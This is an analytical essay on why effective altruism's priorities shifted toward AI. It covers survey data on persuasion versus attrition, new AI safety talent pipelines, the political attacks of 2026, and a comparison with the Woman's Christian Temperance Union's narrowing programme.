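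Moss's comparison also shows that each year's newcomers favoured long-term causes more than the previous year's had when they joined, although the 2017 survey, which offered different options, fits this pattern less well. Later recruits may have joined a movement that already talked more about AI. In a follow-up survey over the winter of 2023–24, 32% of respondents thought they would probably not have got involved if the movement had neglected the causes they cared about at the time. If they are right, a change in the movement's priorities also changes who joins.

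Rethink Charity's 2019 survey asked people directly whether their priority had changed since they first became involved, and 42% of the 1,944 who answered said it had. Of those who had switched, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change, the next most common starting point. Just over half of all switchers chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad cause. People who had switched away from global poverty moved to many different causes, and although AI was the most common, most of them chose something else.

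Of the respondents who prioritised the long-term future, 55% had a different priority when they joined, while 84% of those who prioritised poverty had never switched. About 22% of all respondents had switched to the long-term future, and another 18% had favoured it from the start. These figures rely on people's memories, but if the movement had acquired its long-term outlook only by recruiting new people, it would not have had so many converts.

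Some of these people may have changed their minds less than it appears. In a forum discussion of the survey results, one member said that others might have counted them as a convert, though they were still agnostic and had put the community's preferences above their own. The same member suspected that some people felt they had to appear to hold longtermist views to keep their place in the community. Another participant had cared about the long-run future since about 2009 but had not known how to act on it until much later, so their plans had changed rather than their views. Anonymous surveys should reduce the pressure to conform, but they can't distinguish people who were convinced by an argument from people who went along with their friends.

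### Involvement predicts support for AI better than entry year

In recent surveys, people's level of engagement predicts their priorities better than the year they joined. Respondents rate their own engagement on a five-point scale, and the organisers often group the top two levels as "highly engaged". Ballan calls engagement by far the strongest predictor of priorities in 2024. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term causes that help people. Less engaged respondents would give 29.7% and 45.8%. Entry year added little in a regression that also accounted for age, gender, ethnicity and student status.

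The results were slightly different in the 2022 survey, where recent joiners gave higher ratings to almost every cause except animal welfare. This reflects how they used the scale more than what they preferred. Older respondents leaned towards near-term causes, but a single survey cannot show whether people's views change as they age, so this does not establish that an ageing movement will drift back towards poverty. In 2024, age had no substantial link with how people wanted to divide the money.

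In 2018, Rethink Priorities had also found that it mattered little when someone first heard of effective altruism, once the analysts controlled for other factors. None of their models explained more than 17% of the variation in people's priorities, so these data don't capture most of what leads one effective altruist to choose AI and another malaria.

Time in the movement may still affect members' views on AI. If members become more involved each year, and involvement makes them worry more about AI, then a regression that compares equally involved people will find no effect of time, because it controls for the involvement that produces the effect. The 2018 results fit this account. Newer members were less likely to belong to LessWrong or the EA Forum, and people who belonged to those forums tended to show more support for AI as a cause.

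Engagement is also a questionable measure of commitment. One reader of the 2022 results objected that the scale mostly reflects working directly for the cause, so people who donate to fight poverty or work outside the movement's organisations count as less engaged even if they are just as dedicated. By Moss's description, the highest level consists roughly of organisation staff and group leaders. The level below is for people who have, for example, attended a major conference, organised a meetup or applied for career advice. An accountant who gives half her salary to malaria charities but never goes to a conference would probably put herself in the middle of the scale, while a junior employee of an AI safety organisation in the movement could put himself at the top.

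There is good evidence for this objection. In 2024, 37.8% of less engaged respondents said that giving was their main way of doing good, compared with 17.4% of the highly engaged. 80,000 Hours has also promoted AI careers strongly, so someone who follows its advice is likely to gain both a job in AI and a high engagement score. On the other hand, Rethink Priorities found in 2019 that people's ratings of their own engagement matched their activities, including ones open to anybody, such as joining a local group. The scale measures closeness to the movement's institutions fairly well, but it measures how much someone sacrifices for others less well.

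The distinction matters because the movement's leaders have used engagement to judge whom they speak for. In *New data suggests the leaders' priorities represent the core*, Ben Todd argued that the leaders' priorities matched those of the most engaged half of the community, some 1,000 to 2,000 people. He saw the real divide as being between this core and newer or moderately engaged members. Critics replied that the core might agree with the leaders because those who disagreed had left or had never become engaged. If so, the agreement is not evidence that the leaders' arguments were persuasive.

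### Did the sceptics leave?

Moss has repeatedly warned that selective attrition could explain part of the link between engagement and long-term causes. In 2019, according to Rethink Priorities, 43% of respondents said their interest in effective altruism had risen over the past year, and 18% said it had fallen. Among those whose interest had fallen, the most common reason was being too busy, and the second, which 12% of them gave, was a mismatch between their own priorities and the community's.

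That is only about 2% of all respondents. If all of them left, they had rated AI two points below everyone else, and the same happened every year, the average rating would rise by about 0.04 points a year, or 0.2 over five years. This is a rough calculation, and the two-point gap is a generous assumption. But the survey misses people who had already left, and disagreement over causes may have been much more common among them.

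Moss also found that, within the most engaged group in 2020, those who had been involved for longer were clearly less supportive of near-term causes than those who had joined since 2016. Moss would expect roughly this pattern if supporters of near-term causes were dropping out, though it would be odd for that to happen only among the most engaged. Persuasion could produce the same pattern, because longer-standing members have had more time to change their minds.

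In 2024, people who rated AI more highly as a cause tended to be more satisfied with the community. Satisfaction was highest among people who gave poverty a middling rating, and lower among those who gave it the top rating. After the FTX collapse, many dissatisfied members complained that the movement focused too much on AI and other existential risks.

But dissatisfied people do not always leave. In the same 2024 survey, respondents who rated poverty highly were about as likely to expect to stay for another three years as those who rated AI highly. Climate change was the only cause for which a higher rating went with a lower expectation of staying. These answers make it less likely that supporters of poverty work are about to leave en masse, but they do not rule out selective attrition, because people are poor at predicting their own commitment.

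Selective attrition probably raised the average rating of AI, but the surveys don't measure it directly. The 16-point gain among people who answered twice is direct evidence that people changed their minds, so persuasion is the better-supported explanation for the years up to 2017. The evidence for persuasion after that is weaker because the 2019 results depend on respondents' memories.

### The rise since 2022

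Between 2022 and 2024, ratings of AI and animal welfare rose while those of other causes held steady or fell. In 2022, 46% of respondents agreed with the longtermist claim that the effect of our actions on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. By 2024, average agreement had fallen by about a tenth of a point. The drop is tiny, but it counts against the explanation that AI rose because more members accepted the philosophical case for putting the far future first.

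A simpler explanation is that AI systems improved quickly and people noticed. One commenter on the 2024 results pointed out that many effective altruists expect dangerous AI within about ten years, so they can justify working on it without appealing to people born a century from now. Moss replied that respondents who rated AI highly still allocated almost twice as large a share of resources to longtermist causes. But the survey's label for those causes included global catastrophic risks, so someone worried only about a disaster in 2030 could reasonably have chosen it. Moss had better evidence that respondents who rated AI highly also tended to agree that the long-term future matters most. That link remained strong in 2024, so the longtermist argument still mattered to many people who prioritized AI, even if it did not cause the latest rise.

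Rethink Priorities found that satisfaction with the community fell after the FTX collapse, although it stayed positive overall. If people who joined to reduce poverty were more likely than others to leave because of the scandal, AI's average rating would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

### Following people from 2022 to 2024

Moss has shown how to test such explanations, using political views instead of causes. Someone had noticed that fewer respondents called themselves left-wing in 2024 and suspected that left-wingers had left the movement after its scandals. Analysts can link the answers of respondents who log in or give an email address, and just over 90% did so in both 2022 and 2024.

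Moss could not trace 77% of the 2022 respondents on the left, 73% of the centre-left or 74% of the centre. The figures were higher for the centre-right (85% of only 61 people) and the right (83% of only 18). Most of the missing people probably skipped the survey, so these are not drop-out rates. But if unusually many left-wing respondents had dropped out, they should have been harder to trace than the centre-left and the centre, and there was little difference.

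Of the 228 left-wingers Moss could trace, 27% now placed themselves on the centre-left, while only 2% of the traced centre-left had moved the other way. The left had therefore shrunk largely because people changed how they described themselves. The averages alone were equally consistent with left-wingers leaving the movement.

The same method could answer much of the question about AI. An analyst would compare how highly the traced and untraced respondents of 2022 rated AI that year, then measure how much the traced respondents' ratings had changed by 2024. If the untraced respondents rated AI much lower, selective attrition would become a serious explanation for the recent rise. If both groups gave similar ratings and the traced respondents later raised theirs, persuasion or events would be a more likely explanation.

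The tracing also shows that roughly 730 people, about two in five of the 2024 respondents whom Moss could have linked, had answered the survey in 2022. The rest had joined the movement since, skipped the 2022 survey or answered it under another address. When the sample changes this much in two years, small changes in an average may just reflect who answered.

### People who never took up the name

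Even perfect tracing would cover only people who consider themselves effective altruists. In 2015, 2,904 people took the survey seriously, but .impact analysed only the 2,352 who identified with the movement. The 2018 results on causes also covered only self-identified effective altruists. Most people outside the movement never see the survey, because the organisers distribute it through the movement's groups, websites and mailing lists.

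This gap in the survey matters more as AI safety develops its own entry routes. Someone who is worried about AI and joins effective altruism raises the survey's average rating of AI. If the same person instead takes an AI safety course, finds a job in the field and never identifies as an effective altruist, they are not counted. If enough people take that route, effective altruism's new members could look less interested in AI each year, even as the number of people entering AI safety grows.

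## AI safety entrants without an effective altruist identity

In 2022, students who worried about AI usually had to go through an effective altruism club to do anything about it. One organiser who surveyed student groups that year knew of 16 with substantial AI safety activities, most of them effective altruism clubs. Today a student can join an AI safety group, take an online course, win a research fellowship and get a job in the field without identifying as an effective altruist. Many people seem to do so, though nobody has a good count.

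### Building a separate way in

The early AI safety groups relied on AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course that the AI researcher Richard Ngo designed in January 2021. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Each week, students read for about two and a half hours, then met in groups of four to six with a facilitator for ninety minutes. The course required no background in computer science. It started with how machine learning works, then covered existential risk and research on controlling AI.

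In 2022, supporters of separate AI safety groups argued that a club with AI in its name should reach people whom effective altruism clubs missed, because the words "effective altruism" suggest nothing about AI to most computer science students. They also suggested leaving "existential risk" out of the publicity to look more mainstream. Such a group would attract people through their interest in AI and bring up the danger later.

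By mid-2023, an organiser who had helped run the AI safety group at MIT reported that its programmes had received about five times as many applications as effective altruism ones, with similar publicity. About two dozen students with international competition prizes or serious research experience took part in the AI safety programmes, and very few in the effective altruism ones. Graduate students and professors also got more involved. The organiser thought that Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge had seen similar but slightly smaller differences. However, the organiser favoured the switch to AI safety groups, and the figures come from the academic year in which FTX collapsed and ChatGPT came out, which would have given AI an unusual advantage whatever the clubs were called.

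The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) helped build this alternative to its own clubs. According to a 2024 CEA review of its university work, it piloted a support programme for AI safety organisers and then spun it off. Kairos, an organisation founded in mid-2024 to bring more talented people into AI safety, took over the programme. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy also made Kairos responsible for funding student organisers, and Kairos combined the funding and mentoring in one programme, the Pathfinder Fellowship.

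The number of participants has since risen quickly. Kairos (2026) reports that Pathfinder has gone from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Kairos also runs SPAR, which pairs beginners with experienced researchers. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people. Many applicants say that recent developments drew them in, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kairos thinks many of the extra applications are weak, but the number of strong ones has risen too. About 80 alumni of its programmes now work full-time at organisations it considers central to AI safety.

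*A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a 2026 guide to the field, advises newcomers to try SPAR or the courses of BlueDot Impact and ARENA before applying to more selective programmes such as MATS, where applicants with no other experience have little chance. Jobs are also competitive, and one reader of the guide estimated that each post attracts 300 to 500 applicants. Entrants include experienced professionals as well as students. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience described the move as the most complicated career change they had made.

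The field these people are trying to enter is still small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it grew from the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. Technical research doubled from 300 to 600, while non-technical work such as policy grew from 100 to 500.

This route has a different name from effective altruism and recruits separately, but its funding and contacts are much less separate. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given Kairos $50 million for two years. One mid-career grantmaker recalled seeing a Coefficient job on LinkedIn and writing to an old classmate who worked there, who sent links to 80,000 Hours and two similar careers services. Coefficient turned the grantmaker down, but the links led to a BlueDot course, and the grantmaker thought none of this would have been likely without them. People can therefore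 get a lot of help from effective altruists in entering AI safety without ever joining the movement.

### Are AI safety groups displacing effective altruism groups?

If AI safety groups were displacing effective altruism groups, there should be fewer effective altruism groups as AI safety groups spread, especially at universities that have both. Nobody has counted both consistently, so the available figures give only a rough idea.

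| Year | Effective altruism | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 150 university groups and 25 mixed university and city groups in CEA's census | 16 groups with substantial activities, rising to about 30 by November |
| 2023 | Over 100 people in each round of CEA's organiser programmes | No comparable figure |
| 2025 | About 935 graduates of introductory courses at groups CEA supports, up from about 760 in 2024 | Kairos takes over funding for student organisers |
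| 2026 | 72 university groups in CEA's organiser programme | Over 100 organisers a semester in Pathfinder; groups at 37 of the top 100 US universities |

The figures of 175 and 72 groups are not directly comparable, because the later figure, 72, covers only groups in one support programme. In a recent online exchange, a student organiser guessed that fewer than 100 university groups were active. A CEA staff member who had suggested a couple of hundred conceded that this estimate was probably too high, because it was based on the 2022 census. The number has probably fallen since that census, but it is unclear by how much.

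CEA also did less for student groups for part of this period. *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?* (Joris, McCurdy and McKinnon, 2023) described a summer with four interns and a summit for experienced organisers. In December 2024, CEA announced that it would not run its usual organiser retreat or summer internship, so that a team of fewer than three full-time staff could concentrate on mentoring. FTX's collapse had damaged the movement's reputation by then, so effective altruism groups might have shrunk even if nobody had started an AI safety group.

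Effective altruism groups then grew again, while AI safety groups were also growing. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people using CEA's programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025, after moderate declines in the two years before. Attendance at introductory events rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500 at student groups in CEA's main support programme, and from 205 to 638 in a smaller pilot programme, which revived Stanford's group among others. This growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI safety is drawing students away from effective altruism out of a fixed pool. But CEA was also supporting more groups, so some of the increase may come from existing groups that had not been counted before.

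The University of Pennsylvania's experience suggests that AI safety can draw organisers away from an effective altruism club without producing an AI safety group on the same campus. When Hazem Hassan arrived as a student and looked for the effective altruism club, he found its online chat deserted. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, an April 2026 feature in 34th Street Magazine, a student magazine at the university, reports that by 2024 all the earlier organisers had graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety". Hassan has since revived the club. In July 2026 the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project to start new groups, still listed Pennsylvania among the universities that lacked an AI safety group.

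Elsewhere, effective altruism clubs help start AI safety groups. The founders of the AI safety group at the University of British Columbia found some of their leadership team by asking around at the effective altruism club, according to *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. This helps AI safety, but if the recruits stop organising for their original club, that club can end up like Pennsylvania's.

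AI safety groups may also be taking credit for the work of earlier effective altruism groups. The Seeding Initiative cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, which found that university groups were the most common influence on their careers. Since there were few AI safety groups before 2022, most of those people must have belonged to effective altruism groups. The survey is good evidence that student groups can produce AI safety workers, but it offers little evidence on whether a group devoted to AI alone does so equally well.

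### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

For most of its history, 80,000 Hours compared problems and advised people on which to work on. In 2025 it made AI its strategic focus. Matt Reardon, whose experience of effective altruism retreats goes back to before 2023, took this as an announcement that 80,000 Hours had finished comparing problems and chosen AI. Defenders of such shifts reply that they are more honest, because many of the movement's programmes had long measured their success mainly by career changes into AI, and newcomers might as well know that. Reardon answers that the aim was supposed to be doing the most good, and that someone with a strong drive to help animals might do more good by helping them than as a reluctant AI researcher.

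Many people find effective altruism through 80,000 Hours. In the 2014 and 2015 EA Surveys, between 3% and 5% of respondents said they had first heard of the movement there. By 2024 that share had risen to 15.8%, just behind personal contacts at 17.9%, and it was 24.6% among the newest cohort. LessWrong's share fell from 39.1% in 2014 to less than a tenth. When asked what had been important in getting them involved, 59.2% of respondents chose 80,000 Hours, about three times the share a decade earlier.

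80,000 Hours also sends its own readers to the survey, which inflates these figures. Without the people it referred, its share of first contacts falls from 15.8% to 11.5%, and the share who call it important falls to 53.2%. It is still the most important influence on getting involved.

All these respondents found 80,000 Hours before it narrowed its focus. Its new readers might join effective altruism already convinced that AI is the top priority, which would make the movement's newest members more concerned about AI. Or they might follow its advice straight into AI safety without ever joining, and effective altruism would lose one of its largest sources of recruits. The 2024 survey can't show which will happen, but the next one should give an early indication if it compares people who found 80,000 Hours before and after the change.

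### How many AI safety workers are effective altruists?

There seems to be no good estimate of how many people enter AI safety without identifying as effective altruists. Several organisations have collected data on people in the field, but the published figures cover their jobs, interests or values and leave out whether they consider themselves effective altruists.

| Evidence | Who it covers | What it records | Main weakness |
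|---|---|---|---|
| AE Studio survey, spring 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers | Values, personality, views on research | Recruited mostly through LessWrong and the EA Forum |
| MATS applications, 2024 | 719 applicants to two rounds who gave their gender | Research interests | Covers applicants, many of whom never enter the field |
| CEA career tracking, 2025 | About 2,700 people in jobs CEA considers high-impact | Use of CEA's programmes in the previous three years | Covers every cause and misses people who never used CEA |
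| Kairos alumni, 2026 | About 80 people in full-time AI safety jobs | Current employer | Covers one organisation's alumni |

The AE Studio survey comes closest. AE Studio is a technology company that does some alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on a questionnaire for alignment researchers. The company sent a parallel questionnaire to about 250 effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. Both asked about personality and values, but each had its own statements about debates in its community. For example, the researchers rated their agreement with "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development".

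AE Studio sorted people by their work, so the two groups do not separate effective altruists from everyone else in AI safety. The second questionnaire was for effective altruists who did not do technical alignment research. Those who did would have belonged in the first group, alongside colleagues who had never heard of the movement. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from traits common among alignment researchers, regardless of whether they identify as effective altruists.

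Another problem is that AE Studio found nearly all its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where people who came to AI safety through a machine learning degree are least likely to be. Critics also doubted that the respondents were typical researchers. The company gave $40 to charity for each eligible response, and 37 of the 93 researchers whose choices it listed picked AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money. One respondent had seen the survey in the camp's chat and wanted to help the camp, but wasn't sure they had done enough research to count as a researcher. The company replied that about 80% of the researchers had funding for their work, that three-quarters had done it for over a year, and that some came from OpenAI, Anthropic and other well-known employers.

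Experience affected the answers. About 55% of the researchers who had published a paper supported a pause or slowdown, compared with about 75% of those who had not. The sample of effective altruists looked unrepresentative. They rated AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare, whereas David Moss found that the more than 500 EA Survey respondents who worked for the movement's organisations gave AI and pandemics the highest priority. These results are all more than two years old, and the field has grown a great deal since.

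A better survey would draw a random sample of staff at AI safety organisations and ask whether they consider themselves effective altruists now and whether they ever did. The second question would separate people who dropped the name from people who never used it. Without it, researchers could not tell whether a fall in identification came from new entrants or from veterans, which would have very different implications for the movement's future.

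### What draws the new entrants

There are no good numbers on the new entrants' motives, so most of the evidence comes from insiders' impressions. The MIT organiser thought in 2023 that a large share of people working full-time on existential risk from AI, perhaps most, were not motivated mainly by concern for future generations. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that many people now join because they care about AI, and that AI safety is in practice becoming a separate movement. Olvera joined effective altruism in 2017 and knows people throughout AI safety, but this account is still limited to one person's circle.

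Some people come to AI safety without catastrophic risks in mind. *AI Safety University Organizing* describes a physics professor who joined a student group to learn how to reduce bias in her research, then discovered how much else the subject covered. The organisers had played down catastrophic risks at first and let participants encounter them gradually through the reading.

Reardon described how this can change a group's culture in a story he says is partly fictionalised. He went to a 2025 retreat of about 25 people, run by a local effective altruism group that had taken a neutral name. He would once have expected about 70% of the attendees to be vegetarian, but only three or four were. When someone gave a short talk on earning to give, the audience reacted much as outsiders might. A few people asked whether charities work at all, and a few took mild offence. Apart from some mention of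 pandemics, the other sessions were nearly all about AI. A partly fictionalised account of one retreat can't show what is happening across the field, but it illustrates how habits associated with effective altruism, such as giving money away and eating no meat, may disappear when a group keeps its causes but changes its recruits, because concern about AI doesn't automatically lead to those habits.

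The people in the Pennsylvania article came to AI safety in several ways, some of them through effective altruism. Hassan had wanted since childhood to learn how to do good, and he found the movement while still at school. He planned to become an entrepreneur and donate his income. Then he read a forecasting study in which even the sceptical forecasters gave a 7.6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and he began to think that little else was worth his time. Through what Mannheim called "fresh contact", Hassan reached the same conclusion as the founders, but in a few years instead of a decade.

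Evan Osgood first took the danger from AI seriously at the Atlas Fellowship, a 2022 summer camp for gifted teenagers, after alignment researchers spoke there about their work. Coefficient Giving and FTX's charitable fund paid for the camp. Osgood now studies how attackers can hijack chatbots with hidden instructions, and also helps a charity for Ukrainian refugees. Samuel Ratnam, another Atlas fellow, does alignment research and lives in a shared house for people in AI safety. Ratnam recalls that the worksheets at a second fellowship seemed to "indoctrinate you into an ideology", and that he tried to win other students over when he later returned to help run it.

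Brian Berkey, a professor at the same university, shows how far apart the generations can be. Peter Singer's essay on famine gripped Berkey at 18. He lived on cheap noodles as a student so he could donate, and still gives to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor people. Berkey thinks the risk of human extinction deserves more attention than it used to get, but rejects the idea that creating future people matters as much as helping those already alive. He wants the movement to be broadly progressive and fears that it will shrink to a small group of people who think about AI.

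Other students kept their distance because of how effective altruists had treated them. Crystal Lin resigned as co-president of the club at the University of Toronto because she felt she was being used to change other people's careers. A woman whom 34th Street Magazine calls Alice says that three men at the Atlas camp challenged her feminism, and that one of them, an instructor, argued until she cried. She avoided the community afterwards. These accounts show that someone might care about AI, or about doing good, and still have personal reasons not to call themselves an effective altruist, though six or seven people chosen by a journalist can't show which reasons are most common.

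The entrants' politics probably differ from those of effective altruists as well. In AE Studio's survey, about 55% of alignment researchers identified as progressive, compared with about 80% of effective altruists. Only four researchers and two effective altruists identified as conservative. The researchers scored higher on valuing individual liberty and lower on compassion. They were also younger, mostly under 30, and men outnumbered women by nearly nine to one, compared with two to one among the effective altruists. Because of how AE Studio formed its samples, these figures describe technical researchers in 2024 better than people who avoid the effective altruist label. The many people who have since joined policy work may be quite different.

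### The attacks of 2026

Until recently, newcomers could ignore effective altruism or call themselves effective altruists with few consequences. FTX's collapse in 2022 did less damage among students than the MIT organiser had expected, because most of them saw it as a story about cryptocurrency. In 2026 the effective altruist name became a political liability, at least in Washington.

The Department of War's slogan against effective altruism in September was one of several attacks. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to try to force the US military into submission, and Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, called its ideology "dangerous". eNCA reports that a White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families", a jab at their work on animal welfare. David Sacks, an investor who advises President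 Trump, has called groups with ties to the movement part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher AI rules.

Nolan and Forlini explain the attacks as a way to discredit wider worries about AI before they lead to legislation. The administration fears that regulation would help China and hurt a stock market that AI companies have lifted. Effective altruism is a convenient target because opponents can portray it as an out-of-touch elite: about 70% of its members lean left, some have argued for open borders, and most are white, male and highly educated. Nolan and Forlini report that hostility to AI has grown since the campaign began, so it does not seem to have reassured the public.

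Effective altruists have responded by explaining their movement. Zachary Robinson of CEA told eNCA that its ideas are strange enough for people to misunderstand, and that he sees the attention as a chance to be more open. He cited attendance at a mid-October conference in New York as a sign of the movement's health, though many attendees may have made their plans before the attacks. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thinks it is good that the movement has no leader, even if this means its story sometimes goes untold. One attendee called it a movement of values rather than identity, and if that is right, people could stop using the name without losing much.

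Olvera defends effective altruism partly by separating it from its most alarming members. Olvera cites an estimate that charities recommended by GiveWell have saved about 340,000 lives. People who think AI will probably kill everyone are a loud minority even within AI safety. Most of the people Olvera knows in the field work on narrower problems, such as computer chips, cybersecurity and tests of how models fail, and many of them would rather not use the "AI safety" label either. If critics discredit that label too, researchers may call their work security or evaluation, and even a careful count of "AI safety workers" would miss them.

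How much it hurts to be known as an effective altruist depends on the job. It probably hurts most for someone who advises Republican politicians or wants to work for the government, and least for a researcher in London whose colleagues don't care. Policy and other non-technical work has also grown faster than the rest of the field, so many new entrants are in the jobs where the label can hurt most. Some will avoid effective altruism because they disagree with it, while others will agree with it but keep quiet. A survey taken after September 2026 would count both groups as not identifying with the movement, unless those keeping quiet trusted its promise of anonymity.

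The attacks may change effective altruism too. If casual supporters drop the name and committed ones keep it, the remaining members will seem more dedicated, even though no individual has changed. It is harder to predict whether they will care more or less about AI. People who work on AI policy have the strongest reason to leave, while those who mainly give to malaria charities can more easily ignore the attacks.

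### Does it matter what entrants believe?

Supporters of an open field argue that AI safety needs skilled people more than it needs people with a particular ethics. Someone who can stop spies from stealing a powerful model is equally useful whether they worry about future generations or about their own children. An open field can also recruit conservatives, civil servants and professors who would never join a philosophical movement. Supporters add that people don't need to be impartial altruists to want to prevent a catastrophe that could kill them. The MIT organiser also argued that the work teaches much of what effective altruists value, because people who want to reduce the risk have to work out whether research or policy does more.

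Reardon worries that organisations that recruit people to pursue a means will eventually forget the end. An organisation might play down the risk of extinction to gain allies, intending to use its influence to reduce that risk later. It hires people for their contacts and experience, and they care somewhat less about extinction than the founders did. The staff who care most notice the change and leave, which makes the next change easier. By the time the organisation has the influence it wanted, nobody there remembers that it was meant for preventing extinction. This is selective attrition within a single workplace, and it could happen without anyone changing their mind.

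He saw early signs of this in BlueDot's teaching. The shortest summary of AI risks in its reading list covered discrimination, copyright, worker exploitation and faulty self-driving cars before the dangers he considered most serious. He had also met several people who had finished the course and seemed unaware that anyone worried about human extinction. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* reports a similar impression of research fellowships, where many successful applicants care little about existential risk and might choose a job at an AI company over one at a safety organisation. The guide suggests that programmes spend time on why these risks deserve priority, but expresses doubt that this would work. Both accounts are personal impressions, without figures for how common such people are.

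Effective altruism clubs may not have been much better at teaching people to choose between causes. *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, written by a former organiser, reports that nearly every highly engaged member settled on AI safety, whatever their background. The exceptions were mostly people who had cared about animals or studied biology before they joined. The organiser doubted that many members had compared the causes rigorously. If the organiser is right, students who join AI safety groups today may be skipping a comparison that many earlier students never made rigorously either.

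In *Rekindling the Fire*, McCurdy, who runs CEA's work with groups, argues for keeping groups that teach the principles first because they motivate people, give them a place to discuss hard questions and help them act on their values. Supporters of such groups have also argued that if an 18-year-old needs at least five years to become useful in AI safety, and the critical period is the next ten, at least half of it will be over before they can help. Teaching them to think about doing good in general would then be the safer choice.

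That argument has weakened because Kairos now expects its most promising participants to make a difference within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it used to assume. The new estimate covers only roughly the top tenth of participants in SPAR and the top third in Pathfinder, and Kairos has an obvious interest in believing it. Some of these participants also made a difference that quickly by dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs, which is a large risk for a cause they had discovered a few months earlier.

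The entrants' ethics matter more if the field will have to change direction often. For a fixed task, such as testing whether a model will help someone build a weapon, motives hardly matter as long as people do the work well. But suppose it became clear that AI systems would reliably obey their owners, and that the greater danger was a small group using obedient AI to seize power. Some research on making AI obedient would then do little good, and might even help such a group. A researcher who joined to prevent catastrophe would have a reason to drop that research, while one who joined because the technical problem was fascinating could carry on in the same job, probably with the same funding.

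## The Woman's Christian Temperance Union: a broad programme narrows and its leaders age

American women founded the Woman's Christian Temperance Union in 1874 to fight alcohol, whose harm many of them had seen in drunken husbands. The union helped win Prohibition, the national ban on making and selling alcoholic drinks that lasted from 1920 to 1933, and went on demanding a ban for decades after it was repealed. The union still held that goal after nearly all the women who first chose it had died, but the rest of its programme and its reasons for opposing drink changed a great deal.

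### "Do Everything"

The first president, Annie Wittenmyer, wanted the union to concentrate on alcohol and stay out of politics. Frances Willard, who took over in 1879 at 40, believed it could succeed only by entering politics. Under the slogan "Do Everything", the union campaigned for temperance, women's right to vote, an eight-hour working day and a living wage. By Willard's death in 1898 it had set up more than thirty departments, including ones for kindergartens, prisons, world peace and work among railway employees. It had become the largest women's organisation of the nineteenth century, according to *Truth-Telling*, an online history of Willard and the journalist Ida B. Wells.

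The programme was broad because members saw alcohol as both a cause and a consequence of wider social problems, so better wages might reduce drinking and less drinking might reduce poverty. The breadth also won allies. Cedarville University's *The Journals of Martha E. McMillan* recounts that the Knights of Labor, a workers' organisation, endorsed temperance after the Temperance Union had supported the labour movement. Many of the causes also had a religious purpose. Members hoped that better prisons would spare prisoners suffering and convert them to Christianity.

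The union's treatment of its Black members shows how much depended on who ran a department. Black women joined from the start, but when the union created a Department of Work Among Colored People in 1880, its first heads were white. Frances Watkins Harper became the first Black superintendent of its northern branch in 1883 and found that the white leadership gave her initiatives little support. She also clashed with Willard over how to deal with white members in the South. By about 1890 the union had abolished both Harper's post and the department. It restored the department in 1893 after Lucy Thurman, one of the union's longest-standing Black members, proposed this at a vote. Harper stayed in the union out of loyalty to the women she had recruited, even though she did not control what it did for them.

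### How the programme narrowed

The best measurements of the change come from the sociologist Joseph Gusfield's *Social Structure and Moral Reform* (1955). Gusfield read the union's journals and reports and interviewed its leaders. He also classified the committee reports in every fifth annual report by the interests they expressed, including "humanitarian reform" (improving the lives of disadvantaged people) and "moral reform" (correcting people's conduct). A committee report could count under several headings, so the percentages for each period add up to more than 100%.

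| Interest expressed | 1879–1903 (98 reports) | 1904–1928 (127 reports) | 1929–1949 (81 reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian reform | 78.6% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| Moral reform | 23.5% | 30.7% | 37.0% |
| Temperance | 26.5% | 33.1% | 48.2% |
| Other | 15.3% | 18.0% | 1.2% |

A widely available copy of this table gives 125.8% for humanitarian reform in the last period, which is almost certainly a misprint for 25.8% (21 of the 81 reports).

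Humanitarian reform lost two-thirds of its share, while that of temperance nearly doubled. The reports also became more specialised. The column totals show that the average report covered 1.44 interests in the first period, 1.28 in the second and 1.12 in the third. But the narrowing was slow. Humanitarian reform was still the most common interest between 1904 and 1928, when the union was winning its greatest victory, and temperance overtook it only in the last period. The count is limited because committees on prisons and prohibition each produce a report even if one has ten times the other's money.

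The women who led the union during the early narrowing had worked with Willard or come of age during her presidency, so that narrowing can't be a case of newcomers throwing out the founders' ideas. Lillian Stevens was president from 1898 to 1914 and Anna Gordon from 1914 to 1925. Gordon, who was in office when Prohibition began, had been Willard's secretary for about twenty years. Ella Boole, who followed her, was 21 when Willard became president.

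Events outside the union explain some of the narrowing. In 1893 reformers in Ohio founded the Anti-Saloon League, a single-issue group. According to Patheos, a website about religion, the League was a national force by 1895 and overtook the union within a few years. Some accounts also date the union's own turn towards prohibition to 1893, five years before Willard died. As more politicians took a ban seriously, working for one became more worthwhile than it had been in the 1870s. And after American women won the vote in 1920, the union no longer had to work for one of the largest goals on Willard's list.

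Willard's death may still have mattered. She had held the broad programme together for 19 years, and her successors had less reason to defend the parts that had been her personal causes. Gusfield's periods are too long to test this, because the first ends five years after her death. A year-by-year count could show whether humanitarian work dropped suddenly in 1898 or had already begun to decline.

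### Membership by decade

Narrowing the programme did not drive members away, at least while Prohibition was in prospect.
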